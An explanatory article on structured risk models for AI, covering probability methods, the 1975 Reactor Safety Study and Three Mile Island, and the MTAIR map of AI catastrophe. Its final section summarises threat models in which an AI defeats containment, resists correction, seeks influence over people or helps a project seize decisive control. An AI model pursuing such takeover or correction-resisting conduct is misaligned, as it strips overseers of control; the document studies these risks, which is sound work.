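# Structured argument models and quantified scenarios in AI risk assessment and governance

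## What argument models and quantified scenarios are

Argument models and quantified scenarios are tools for reasoning about events that have not happened. Researchers, companies and governments use them to work out how an artificial intelligence (AI) system might contribute to a serious harm, such as a crippling cyber attack or the release of an engineered pathogen, and how seriously to take that possibility. Nuclear engineers and military analysts have used similar tools for decades.

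Argument models and quantified scenarios are needed because by the time anyone can count the worst harms from AI, the chance to prevent them will have passed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly and evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so a policymaker who acts early may entrench measures that do not work, while one who waits for conclusive data may leave society exposed. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues that policy can rest on more than observed harm, and counts modelling, simulation and historical comparison as evidence too. Its example is that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict extensive damage. This example somewhat overstates the case, because physicists understand how a bomb works, whereas a prediction about AI usually depends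 on a series of uncertain steps involving attackers, defenders and machines that their own developers cannot fully explain. Argument models and scenarios set out those steps one by one.

### The basic terms

An argument model explicitly sets out the claims behind a conclusion and how they depend on one another, with or without numbers. A claim is a crux of a disagreement if anyone who changed their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use, are a type of argument model.

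A scenario describes a course of events that could happen, without claiming that it will. A quantified scenario adds probabilities, dates or amounts of harm to the steps. A forecast states how likely an event is, so people can score it against what happens. A forecaster who keeps giving 90% to things that do not happen builds up a bad record, but a scenario does not fail merely because events took another course. Quantified scenarios are hard to tell apart from forecasts because their dates and percentages make them look like forecasts, whatever their writers intended.

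A risk model is a causal account of the steps from a source of danger to a harm, with estimates of likelihood and severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) divides the work into scenario building and risk estimation, and argues that both are needed. Estimates made without causal scenarios leave out whole routes to harm. Someone choosing between two precautions also needs the estimates, because scenarios alone give little help with that choice.

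Much of what these tools offer takes the form "if A, then B is likely". As an invented example, suppose that if thieves copied the files of a powerful AI model, they would probably strip out its safeguards within days. A head of security can use that claim without knowing whether a theft will happen. She can conclude that safeguards inside the model offer little protection after a theft, and that money for this danger should go into preventing one. *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model* (Hodges 1991) points out that in formal logic, when A is false, B can be either true or false. The claim therefore gives her no information about a world without the theft. And because her budget is finite and she has other dangers to plan for, she still needs to consider how likely a theft is.

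### Three questions about risk

In *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, the American risk consultants Kaplan and Garrick (1981) reduced risk analysis to three questions: what can happen, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it does happen? Each full answer is a triplet of a scenario, its probability and its damage, and the risk is the whole set of triplets. *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997) gives an example: a fire or explosion, with a 0.01% likelihood, that would cost $100,000, injure two people, damage the environment and embarrass the owner.

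Engineers often reduce this to one number. *Definition of Risk*, a TU Delft textbook chapter, gives the common formula of probability multiplied by consequences, which yields an expected loss in, say, euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick thought this formula misleading and preferred to define risk as probability *and* consequence. For example, a one-in-ten chance of losing €1 million and a one-in-10,000 chance of losing €1 billion both have an expected loss of €100,000, but a medium-sized company would survive the first loss and not the second. Kaplan and Garrick would instead keep a curve that shows the probability of reaching or exceeding each level of damage.

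Kaplan and Garrick also answered an objection that critics had raised against the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, an American estimate of the risks of nuclear accidents. Any list of scenarios is finite and the possibilities are not, so the list may omit the dangerous scenario. They accepted the point and added a category called "other", whose probability the analyst estimates partly from the fact that no unlisted accident has yet occurred. That fact is useful evidence for a fleet of similar reactors that have run for years, but much less useful for AI, where a year without accidents in one generation of systems is weak evidence about the next.

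"Probability" here means a degree of confidence that the evidence supports, which need not be a frequency in repeated trials. An analyst can therefore assign a probability to an event that can happen only once. Kaplan and Garrick set the scale by imagining a basket of coupons numbered from 1 to 1,000. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.632 is as confident of it as of drawing a coupon numbered 632 or lower. They also hold that rational people with identical evidence must arrive at identical probabilities. Even if that is true, experts on AI seldom start from identical evidence.

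### Multiplying the steps

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing given that another is true. The probability of B given A is written P(B | A), and the product rule connects it to the probability that both happen:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

The order of A and B makes no difference to whether both happen, so P(B) × P(A | B) gives the same result. Setting the two products equal and dividing by P(B) gives Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising confidence in A after learning B:

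P(A | B) = P(A) × P(B | A) / P(B)

For a longer chain, the analyst multiplies the probability of the first step by the probability of each later step given all the steps before it. Anna Katariina Wisakanto and colleagues, whose formula Touzet and colleagues reproduce, multiply the probability that a dangerous capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that harm follows if someone does. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, applies the same rule to technical failure, harm and severity. It limits the formula to one defined pathway at a time and does not claim a validated ability to forecast losses. The limit to one pathway matters because a chain that begins with a technical failure leaves out the misuse of a system that is working as designed.

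In a hypothetical five-step attack, a criminal group obtains a capable AI model, gets around its safeguards, uses it to write working attack code, evades the target's defences and does serious damage. Suppose each step, considered by itself, has a probability of 0.5.

| How the steps depend on one another | Calculation | Probability of all five |
|---|---|---|
| Independent: one step gives no information about the others | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 | about 3% |
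| Linked: each later step has probability 0.8 once the earlier ones have happened | 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 | about 20% |
| All or nothing: the steps always occur together | 0.5 × 1 × 1 × 1 × 1 | 50% |

Every row has the same steps with the same individual probabilities. Only the assumed dependence between the steps differs, and it changes the result from about 3% to 50%. The last row would apply if a single unknown fact, such as whether the model is far ahead of the defenders, determined the outcome of all five steps.

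An analyst who asks experts about each step in isolation and then multiplies the answers is assuming, perhaps without noticing, that the steps are independent. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find that most current AI risk models make this assumption and that it is rarely justified. AI abilities tend to rise together, so a system that helps to write malicious software will probably also help to hide it from detection. Analysts have a practical reason to assume independence, because otherwise someone has to estimate a correlation for every pair of quantities. Five quantities form ten pairs, and ten form forty-five. Jackson and colleagues warn that these extra estimates are sometimes so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of including them.

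### The formal methods

A fault tree starts with an unwanted event and works backwards to its causes. Analysts join the causes with AND gates, where every cause has to occur, and OR gates, where one is enough. If two safeguards fail independently, each with a probability of 1 in 100, an accident that requires both failures has a probability of 1 in 10,000, and an accident that either failure could cause has a probability of about 1 in 50. The tree also shows the smallest combinations of failures that would cause the accident, which are good candidates for repair.

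An event tree runs forwards from an initiating event and branches at each point where something may or may not happen. In an example from Touzet and colleagues, a developer releases an AI model without sufficient safeguards, and the model can devise convincing phishing schemes. The tree then branches on whether attackers adapt the model, whether existing defences detect the new method and, if they don't, whether the attack compromises critical infrastructure. The outcomes range from minor disruption to a widespread power failure, and the probability of each is the product of the probabilities along its path.

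A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables joined by arrows, in which each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its direct causes. The success of an AI-assisted cyber attack might depend on the model's abilities, the attacker's resources and the target's weaknesses. When analysts get new evidence about one of these variables, they can use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities elsewhere in the network. The tables grow quickly, from eight entries for three yes-or-no causes to 1,024 for ten. The arrows in a standard network also cannot form a loop, which makes it hard to represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

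Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgements, with their uncertainty, from people who know the subject. In the Delphi method, one common version, experts answer anonymously, a facilitator sends them a summary of the group's estimates and reasons, and they revise their answers. Anonymity reduces the influence of dominant personalities, but it does not make up for gaps in the experts' knowledge. Participants in the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper remarked that few people understand both AI and the field in which it might do harm.

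Analysts use Monte Carlo simulation when they don't know a calculation's inputs exactly. They give each input a range of values with probabilities attached. A computer then draws a value from every range, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times to produce a distribution of results. That distribution can be no more reliable than the ranges the analysts chose, and drawing each input separately assumes that the inputs are independent.

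Sensitivity analysis means changing a model's inputs or assumptions to see how much the result changes. In the five-step attack with independent steps, raising one probability from 0.5 to 0.6 raises the total from 3.1% to 3.75%. Assuming complete dependence instead of independence, with every step still at 0.5, raises the total from 3.1% to 50%.

### Wrong inputs and wrong structure

Those two changes correspond to uncertainty about inputs, such as whether a step has a probability of 0.5 or 0.6, and structural uncertainty, such as whether the steps are independent or are the right steps at all. More data usually reduces input uncertainty but may not reduce structural uncertainty. Touzet and colleagues illustrate this with a system that detects phishing. An analyst who treats every attempt as an independent trial with the same odds will underestimate the chance of an eventual breach, however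 precisely they measure the past success rate, because attackers learn from their failures.

Hodges, who studied military models at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, complained that many modelling papers imply uncertainty only about parameters, when "a little questioning" shows that the analysts face a more serious kind. A Monte Carlo result can mislead in the same way, because its spread covers only the uncertainty that analysts put into the model. Jackson and colleagues suggest building several models with different structures, so that agreement between them raises confidence and disagreement points to the assumptions that matter most. Agreement needs to be interpreted with some care, though, because models can also agree when their builders share a mistaken assumption.

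### What the tools can be used for

People usually test a model by comparing its results with what happened. Models of AI catastrophe mostly can't be tested this way, because the catastrophes have not occurred and the work aims to prevent them. Hodges faced a similar difficulty with models of combat. He called a model "bad" if data contradicted it, if it was grossly implausible in some respect, or if nobody had the data to test it, but argued that even a bad model has legitimate uses, from bookkeeping to illustrating an idea that someone wants to promote. *Why Model?* (Epstein 2008) lists sixteen reasons other than prediction for building a model. In work on AI risk, models most often serve five purposes, each of which requires a different standard of accuracy.

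Exposing assumptions is the least demanding use of a model. The model has to set out somebody's reasoning faithfully, and the conclusion has to follow from the premises. The premises may be false, since part of the purpose is to find that out. Jackson and colleagues consider a risk model worth building even before anyone adds numbers, because building it reveals hidden assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

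To locate a disagreement, both sides must also accept the layout as a fair picture of what they think. Suppose two analysts agree on the probabilities of four steps (0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8) but differ on the fifth, which one puts at 0.1 and the other at 0.9. Their totals are about 5% and 47%. They disagree only about the fifth step, so they can stop arguing about the other four, even if both totals are wrong. But if one of them privately expects the harm to come by a route that the chain omits, the comparison will lead them to argue about the wrong thing.

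To show which evidence would matter, a model must also be right about how strongly each input affects the result. If the result barely changes across an input's plausible range, a costly study of that input can wait. But an input may look unimportant only because the analyst connected it to the result incorrectly.

Someone comparing options needs to rank them correctly, even if the totals are wrong. Two models may give very different estimates of annual damage and still rank three precautions in the same order. Hodges shows that even a model known to be false can settle a comparison, provided the direction of its error is also known. US Air Force models of spare parts treated failures as more predictable than decades of data showed them to be. If a flexible repair system outperforms a rigid one in such a model, its advantage should be larger in reality, where failures are less predictable.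 This reasoning works in only one direction. If a combat simulation is easier on new weapons than a battlefield would be, a weapon's failure in the simulation is a reason to reject it, but its success is not a reason to buy it.

Estimating a quantity is the most demanding job because the inputs, the structure and the list of scenarios all have to be roughly right. The list is often incomplete. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues held with 22 experts thought that many current methods may in effect give lower bounds, because they cover only some of the routes to harm. A lower bound can help a company decide which defence to strengthen first, but a regulator needs an upper bound to be assured that the total is below a risk threshold, the level of expected or probable harm that triggers a required response. Even a sound estimate would not settle the decision. Kaplan and Garrick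 held that no risk is acceptable in isolation, and that people accept one only as part of an option whose costs and benefits they prefer to those of the alternatives.

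## The 1975 Reactor Safety Study and its lessons

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, estimated how likely American nuclear power plants were to have a serious accident and how much harm one would do. It was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and Jackson and colleagues draw inspiration from it for AI risk modelling. No American power reactor of the types it covered had melted its fuel, so the study had to estimate the probability of an event that had not yet happened. The first such accident occurred less than four years later, at Three Mile Island.

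### Why the government wanted a probability

Before the 1970s, American regulators judged reactor safety without calculating probabilities. They required designers to show that a plant could withstand a list of "credible" accidents, such as a major break in the cooling system (Bartel, 2016, *WASH-1400*). Designers did not have to plan for a meteor strike, which was considered possible but not credible.

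In 1953 the head of statistics at Hanford, a plutonium production site that General Electric ran for the government, proposed estimating the probability of each small malfunction in a chain leading to disaster and then combining the estimates. Within eight months General Electric concluded that it could not get realistic results. Its staff had trouble imagining all the paths to failure, the statisticians did not know reactors, and the engineers did not know statistics. A government report of 1957 described a worst-case accident with alarming consequences, but gave only rough engineering judgements of its likelihood.

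In 1972 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the predecessor of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate the probability and consequences of reactor accidents. Wellock writes in *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* that Rasmussen expected better computers, fault trees and a growing body of operating data to make this feasible. The AEC also had political reasons for the study. According to a policy statement that NRC chairman Hendrie (1979) sent to Congress, the study was meant to inform recommendations on the Price-Anderson Act, which limits the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. An NRC blog history, *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), adds that some AEC officials wanted to use fault trees to prove that reactors were safe.

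### From a power cut to a release of radioactivity

Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, and it melts if the cooling fails. Rasmussen's team reasoned that a large release of radioactivity was possible only if the fuel melted, so they concentrated on how that could happen. Their event trees branched at each safety system, and they calculated the probability that the system would fail using fault trees, which combined pump failures, valve failures and human errors. A few hundred reactor-years of operation had not produced enough records of such failures, so the team borrowed data from fossil-fuelled power stations and chemical plants. They usually gave these failure rates an uncertainty of a factor of 10 or 100.

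One sequence in the NRC study begins when a pressurised water reactor, one of the two types the team examined, loses grid power.

| Step | Estimate | Running result per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| The plant loses grid power | 0.2 per year | 0.2 |
| The auxiliary pumps that supply cooling water also fail | 0.00015 | 0.00003 |
| Nobody restores grid power within about an hour, and the core melts | 0.2 | 0.000006 |
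| Power returns too late for the systems that protect the containment building | 0.5 | 0.000003 |
| Pressure bursts the containment building | 0.6 | about 0.000002 |

The result is a large release of radioactivity about once in 500,000 reactor-years. The team accounted for dependence between the steps. With grid power available, the auxiliary pumps would fail about 4 times in 100,000. But some of them ran on electricity, and without the grid they depended partly on a diesel generator shared by two neighbouring reactors. Multiplying by the pumps' ordinary failure rate would have given a figure nearly four times too low.

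The team worked through thousands of possible paths and grouped the important ones by how much radioactivity they would release. They then used weather records and census data to estimate deaths, illness and property damage for 140,000 combinations of release, weather and population. They put the total probability of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year.

### The comparison with meteorites

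Most readers knew the study through its executive summary, which compared the risks from 100 reactors, the number expected to be operating by about 1980, with more familiar dangers. According to the summary, reactor accidents would kill 1,000 or more people about once in a million years, as often as meteorites would, while hurricanes killed that many about once in 25 years. It put a person's annual chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in five billion, compared with one in 4,000 for a motor accident. Its charts showed non-nuclear events as about 10,000 times more likely than reactor accidents to cause large numbers of deaths.

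The study's charts comparing nuclear accidents with other disasters counted only deaths soon after the event. The Reactor Safety Study explained that comparable figures for delayed deaths from other kinds of disaster were not available. Its summary estimated that a nuclear accident with a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year would cause 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. That comes to several thousand deaths, which may well exceed the immediate toll. Notes below the charts gave margins of error, which for the nuclear probabilities were a factor of five either way.

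The summary left society at large to decide whether the risk was acceptable. The NRC went further in its press release, calling the study realistic and "soundly based" and saying the risk was very low compared with other natural and man-made risks.

### The Lewis review

Congressman Morris Udall wrote to the NRC with misgivings about the study, particularly its executive summary, and in 1977 the commission appointed a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, judged the study a conscientious and honest effort that used a sound method and gave the most complete picture of reactor accident probabilities then available. They could not tell whether those probabilities were too high or too low, but they were certain that the error bounds were "greatly understated". In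 an interview on the American television programme The MacNeil/Lehrer Report, Lewis agreed that the findings might be right and that there was no way to measure whether they were.

The reviewers blamed sparse data, faulty statistics and an inability to quantify failures with a common cause. The study's treatment of earthquakes illustrates the last problem. Rasmussen's team estimated that an earthquake of the size a plant was designed to survive had a one-in-1,000 chance of disabling any given safety system, and a core melt would generally require two systems to fail. The chance of both failing was one in a million if the failures were independent and one in 1,000 if they always occurred together. Lacking better information, the team chose a value halfway between on a logarithmic scale, about one in 30,000. It concluded that earthquakes added little to the total risk, but Lewis and colleagues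 were not convinced.

The study's treatment of fires raised similar doubts. The team had dismissed large electrical fires on qualitative grounds. In March 1975, while they were still completing the study, a cable fire broke out at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. They then calculated that fires like it would add about 20% to the probability of a core melt, which they considered within their existing margin of error. That may have been true, but they made the calculation only because a fire had happened.

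Other errors made the study too pessimistic. It gave operators little credit for improvising in an emergency, as they had done at Browns Ferry, and many of its inputs reflected regulators' habitual caution. The reviewers could not tell which set of errors was larger. Outsiders could not easily do so either, because the calculations were very hard to follow from one part of the study to another and the study team had handled criticism of the draft poorly. Some of the reviewers' harshest criticism was of the executive summary, which they called a "poor description" of the study that understated both the uncertainties and the full consequences of an accident. Lewis told the commission that the summary read as a public statement that reactors were safe, and that it should not have been presented as part of the report.

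One reviewer, the physicist Frank von Hippel, went further and doubted that the method could give high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. By 1975, reactors had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. If the true rate had been one in 100 per reactor-year, there would still have been a 13% chance of seeing no melts. The record therefore made rates much above one in 100 unlikely, but it could not distinguish one in 1,000 from one in 20,000, so confidence in the lower figure had to come from the model.

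### What the NRC kept

In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary and declared the estimate of overall accident risk unreliable. In the same statement it supported wider use of the study's method, probabilistic risk assessment. Under the instructions that accompanied Hendrie's letter, staff could use the study's numbers to compare designs or rank accident sequences if they took the reviewers' criticisms into account, but could not make them the principal basis for a regulatory decision. Anyone comparing nuclear power with other dangers had to state how uncertain the estimates were.

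The study's analysis of a pair of valves shows why the comparative uses were safer. The valves separated high-pressure cooling water from pipes that could not withstand the pressure, and if both failed, radioactivity could bypass the containment building. One valve could fail without anybody noticing, leaving the plant dependent on the other. The team estimated the chance of this accident at about four in a million per year and calculated that testing each valve monthly would make it about 20 times less likely. Monthly testing would be a good idea even if the four-in-a-million estimate were wrong by a wide margin.

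### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost the supply of cooling water to its steam generators. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened as it should have but then failed to close. The President's Commission found that a light in the control room showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. The operators took this to mean that it had closed, and cooling water escaped for more than two hours. Because their instruments led them to think that the system held too much water, they also cut back the emergency cooling, which was working, and part of the core melted.

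Rasmussen's team had anticipated the general kind of accident. They had found that small leaks contributed more than any other initial failure to the probability of a core melt in a pressurised water reactor, and that human error and temporary disturbances, such as a loss of power, were also important. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect these findings. The study's estimate that the most likely core melt would cause fewer than one death among the public also held up, since the containment building kept in most of the radioactivity.

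The study did not capture the particular course of the accident at Three Mile Island. Its fault trees included human errors in testing, maintenance and setting up equipment, but it is harder to represent a crew that misunderstands an accident and turns down a working system. Its event trees allowed only for a complete core melt or none, because the team could not calculate the conditions for a partial one. The study also examined one plant of each main type in detail and treated it as typical, but Three Mile Island's reactor came from a different manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. Relief valves had already stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants, and the company had not told its other customers. A writer for the American Nuclear Society notes that the plant's own safety analysis did not cover leaks from very small breaks, and that a stuck relief valve makes the plant behave quite differently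 from the small breaks the analysis did cover.

### From WASH-1400 to risk-informed regulation

The NRC kept using the method and applied it to more plants. A later NRC study, NUREG-1150, assessed severe accidents at five plants and included accidents with external causes for two of them. The commission also took more care over peer review. In June 1989, it set up a committee to examine the second draft of NUREG-1150, and the American Nuclear Society formed its own committee (Taylor 1990, *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*).

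In 1995 the NRC issued a policy statement endorsing probabilistic risk assessment, and in 1998 it published guidance on using the method to judge plant changes. The NRC calls this approach "risk-informed", meaning that it considers calculated risk alongside engineering judgement and fixed requirements. Under the 1998 guidance, a plant owner proposing a change must show that any increase in risk is small. The owner must also meet existing regulations and preserve safety margins and layers of protection that do not all depend on one another. These requirements provide some protection if the calculation has missed something. Touzet and colleagues found the same combination of fixed guarantees and probabilities in all five industries they surveyed, including aviation and finance.

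### Did the estimates match experience?

A few hundred reactor-years are too few to test an estimate of one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years with much confidence. American plants had accumulated very roughly 400 reactor-years by the time of the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. If the study's estimate was right, the chance of at least one core melt in that time was about 2%. If the true rate was at the top of the study's stated range, five times higher, the chance was about 10%. The accident is therefore evidence against the estimate, but a single accident that melted only part of the core cannot refute it.

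Near misses provide more data. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies* describes a 1982 study in which the NRC screened 19,400 reports of events at American plants from 1969 to 1979. The NRC identified 169 events that might have been early steps towards severe core damage, including 52 significant ones. Three Mile Island ranked first and the Browns Ferry fire second. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of the industry, also argues that plant risk studies assume far fewer mistakes by workers than experience shows. The power industry's research institute, EPRI, reached the opposite conclusion about WASH-1400, holding that its results were most likely quite pessimistic and, at most, too optimistic by a factor of less than four. Both organisations had an interest in the answer, and their disagreement suggests that the operating record could be interpreted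 in quite different ways.

The 2011 accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan is more relevant to the structure of such models than to their totals. An earthquake cut off the grid, the tsunami it caused flooded most of the diesel generators, and three reactors melted down. This was a version of the power-loss sequence in the table above, except that one natural event caused several of the failures and also kept power from being restored. Fukushima doesn't test Rasmussen's figures, which were for American sites, but it shows how badly a calculation based on ordinary power cuts and generator faults could mislead the owner of a plant on a vulnerable coast.

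### Allowing for a flawed model

The philosophers Toby Ord and Rafaela Hillerbrand and the researcher Anders Sandberg put von Hippel's kind of doubt into general form in *Probing the Improbable* (2010). When an expert calculates that a disaster has a certain probability, they argue, the figure is really the probability of the disaster if the calculation is sound. It might not be. The underlying theory could be false, the model could leave out something important, or somebody could have made an arithmetical mistake. If X is the disaster, its full probability is:

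P(X) = P(X | sound) × P(sound) + P(X | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a model gives a disaster a probability of one in a million, the figure that WASH-1400 gave for a year in which reactor accidents killed 1,000 or more people. Suppose also that there is a 1% chance that the model is seriously flawed, and that if it is, the probability of disaster is one in 1,000. Then:

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.99 + 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001099

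The total probability is about eleven in a million, and ten of the eleven come from the possibility that the model is wrong. Further work on the model's inputs could therefore hardly reduce the total. If checking the model cut the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.1%, the total would fall to about two in a million.

A flaw could also mean that the true risk is lower than the model indicates, but this barely affects the result. Even if the disaster were impossible whenever the model was flawed, the total would fall only from 1 in a million to 0.99 in a million. For very small probabilities, doubt about the model therefore nearly always raises the estimate. Such doubt matters much less when a model gives a probability of 30%, because a 1% chance of a flaw can change that figure by at most about one percentage point.

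The obvious objection is that the two new numbers are guesses. Nobody has a record of how often reactor risk models turn out to be seriously flawed, or how often disasters follow when they are. If the risk under a flawed model is one in 100,000, the total risk is about 1.1 in a million, but if it is one in 100, the total is about 101 in a million. An analyst who wants a particular answer can choose guesses that produce it, and anyone who estimates the numbers with a second model has to ask whether that model is also flawed.

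The objection is a good reason not to treat "eleven in a million" as a measurement. But someone who reports the original one in a million is also guessing that the flawed-model term is small enough to ignore. With a 1% chance of a flaw, that term stays below one in a million only if the risk under a flawed model is below one in 10,000. The formula is most useful for checks like this, which show how much confidence in a model a very small estimate requires.

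### What carries over to AI

AI risk modellers can copy the study's approach by looking for a single cause that would defeat several safeguards at once, as the shared diesel generator nearly did in the analysis, and by publishing calculations that outsiders can follow. Like the NRC after 1979, they can also use the results to compare precautions without relying heavily on the overall risk estimate.

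People assessing AI risk lack the kind of failure data Rasmussen had. Reactor pumps are much like pumps in chemical plants, and engineers had watched thousands of pumps fail. Nobody has a comparable record of how often an AI model's safeguards fail against a determined attacker. For this reason, one adaptation that Jackson and colleagues describe gives risk levels in broad bands, with the assumptions written out, instead of deriving single probabilities from past failures.

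Listing every possible failure is also much harder for an AI system than for a reactor. Rasmussen's team could not prove that they had found every important accident, but they knew where the radioactive material was, and they knew that any failure could cause a large release only by melting the fuel. Jackson and colleagues point out that general-purpose AI systems work in open-ended settings where failures cannot be specified and bounded in this way. WASH-1400 also left out deliberate human acts, while models of AI misuse mostly concern people who are trying to cause harm and will look for a route the analyst has missed.

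Fixed requirements could protect against such gaps, as they do in nuclear regulation, but they too are harder to write for AI. An engineer can specify how thick a containment wall must be and inspect it. Touzet and colleagues observe that AI developers have no complete blueprint of how their systems work inside, which makes it hard to give firm guarantees about how the systems will behave. They want more research into AI systems whose safety can be verified. Until AI has requirements that can be checked as a wall can, a regulator who approves a system because its calculated risk is low will be relying on that number more heavily than the NRC has been willing to since 1979.

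## The MTAIR project's map of the AI risk debate

In 2021 and 2022, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project tried to map the debate about catastrophe from advanced AI in one connected diagram. The diagram covered what researchers believed about future AI systems, how those beliefs depended on one another, and which combinations would lead to disaster if true. The team mapped beliefs because they had no machine whose parts engineers could list, as Rasmussen's team had. They planned to add probabilities afterwards but mostly did not.

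### Two earlier diagrams

MTAIR grew out of a diagram in *Clarifying Some Key Hypotheses in AI Alignment*, by the AI safety researchers Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah (2019). Alignment here means getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. Researchers who worried about alignment often disagreed about why it was hard, and Cottier and Shah wanted to help them find out where they diverged. They drew fifteen disputed hypotheses as questions. One was whether existing machine-learning techniques would scale up to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined as a system that at least matches any human at almost all economically relevant mental tasks. Arrows labelled "yes", "no" or "defer" lead from the questions to other questions, possible disasters and research proposals.

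Another question is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing a goal without limit. Someone who answers yes has more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want near-proof of its safety before anyone switches it on. Someone who answers no might expect a collection of specialised AI services instead. Those who can't answer because they find the concept of an agent too confused can defer, which favours basic research into the concept. An arrow on the map means that a "yes" makes the next claim more likely, all else being equal, but doesn't prove it.

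Cottier and Shah left out premises that the AI safety community accepted, such as the claim that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. This kept the diagram readable, but a sceptic who rejects one of those premises will not find that disagreement on it.

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, had earlier drawn a fault tree for one kind of disaster, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and seizes control. Six conditions must all hold:

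- Superintelligence is possible by this route.
- Somebody builds the system that starts the process.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Removing any one condition would prevent this particular catastrophe, so each is a possible place to intervene. Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities, because they thought estimating them rigorously would take much more research.

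Where they did not know how the causes combined, they drew a gate marked "AND/OR?". For example, they could not say whether safety measures built in before launch and measures applied while the system improves itself would each be enough alone, or both would be needed. The chance of failure can be many times higher if both are needed.

### How the map works

Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led MTAIR. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, where Englander worked, paid for the first year, and several members were volunteers. The team published the map in a series of online posts in 2021 and in a summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022). The map drew on an extensive literature review and on discussions with experts.

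Most of the map concerns the arrival and consequences of "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), roughly machines that can do almost all the economically important mental work that people do. The map's main parts are as follows.

| Part of the map | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Progress in hardware, AI research and neuroscience; competition to build HLMI; analogies with cases such as human evolution |
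| Development | Routes to HLMI; how fast AI improves around and after that point; whether training produces a system that pursues a goal of its own |
| Safety research | Whether particular research programmes succeed, and which dangers they would reduce |
| Causes of failure | Misaligned HLMI; one project gaining overwhelming power; AI systems seeking influence over people |
| Outcomes | Catastrophe caused by a dominant project; loss of control to many AI systems |

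The team built the map in Analytica, a commercial program for drawing decision models and calculating their results. An oval or rounded box represents a variable, which may be a hypothesis, a crux or a quantity such as a growth rate. A box with a bold outline is a module, which opens into its own diagram. Small squares represent AND, OR and NOT. A variable that matters in several modules appears as a linked copy in each, so a reader can study one module without tracing lines across the whole map.

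An arrow from one variable to another means that information about the first should change the estimate of the second, whether or not the first causes the second. For example, facts about human evolution may change someone's estimate of how suddenly machine intelligence could improve, although evolution does not cause AI progress. This matters when using the map to choose a policy, because changing the variable at the start of an arrow will not always affect the one at the end.

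Analytica can also attach a calculation to a variable. One module deals with a project that takes over simply by outgrowing the rest of the world economy. The module compares the project's lead over its rivals with the time it would need to produce more than half of world output. In an invented example, a project starts with 0.1% of world output and doubles its own output every month while everyone else's stays the same. It would pass half of world output in about ten months, so it would need a lead of about that length. The team treated the threshold of half of world output as an upper limit on the advantage a project would need, since people have taken over countries through political manipulation with far less than half the wealth.

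### One path from hypothesis to catastrophe

A reader can follow the map without any probabilities. For example, if HLMI could redesign itself or build better successors, progress after HLMI would probably be faster. People would then have less time to notice and correct a misbehaving system, which makes misaligned HLMI more likely. But misaligned HLMI can occur only if somebody builds HLMI, people cannot correct it as they go, and nobody has found a way to align it beforehand.

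Faster progress also makes it more likely that one project gains a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough superiority to overcome all opposition, because a leading project that grows faster pulls further ahead of its rivals. Governments, laws or other AI systems might still stop it. The project must also try to use its advantage, either because the AI seeks influence or because the people in charge tell it to. In the map, catastrophe follows if the leading project gains a decisive advantage and is misaligned.

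The speed of progress therefore affects both halves of that final condition, so multiplying separate estimates of the two could make the result much too low. Researchers who expect very fast progress also have a reason to favour aligning a system beforehand over planning to fix problems as they appear, because aligning it beforehand depends less on how much time people have after HLMI arrives. These conclusions don't require numerical estimates, but they do depend on the team having drawn the arrows correctly.

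Technical success would not close off the path entirely. The team counted a project as misaligned if its AI obeyed its human leaders and those leaders used it to cause a catastrophe. There are also three outcomes in which no project gains a decisive advantage:

| Outcome | Does it require misaligned HLMI? | Does society have to depend on AI? | What else has to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-rolling catastrophe | Yes | Probably | AI systems pursue targets that differ too far from what people want |
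| Correlated automation failure | Yes | Probably | The AI systems seek influence |
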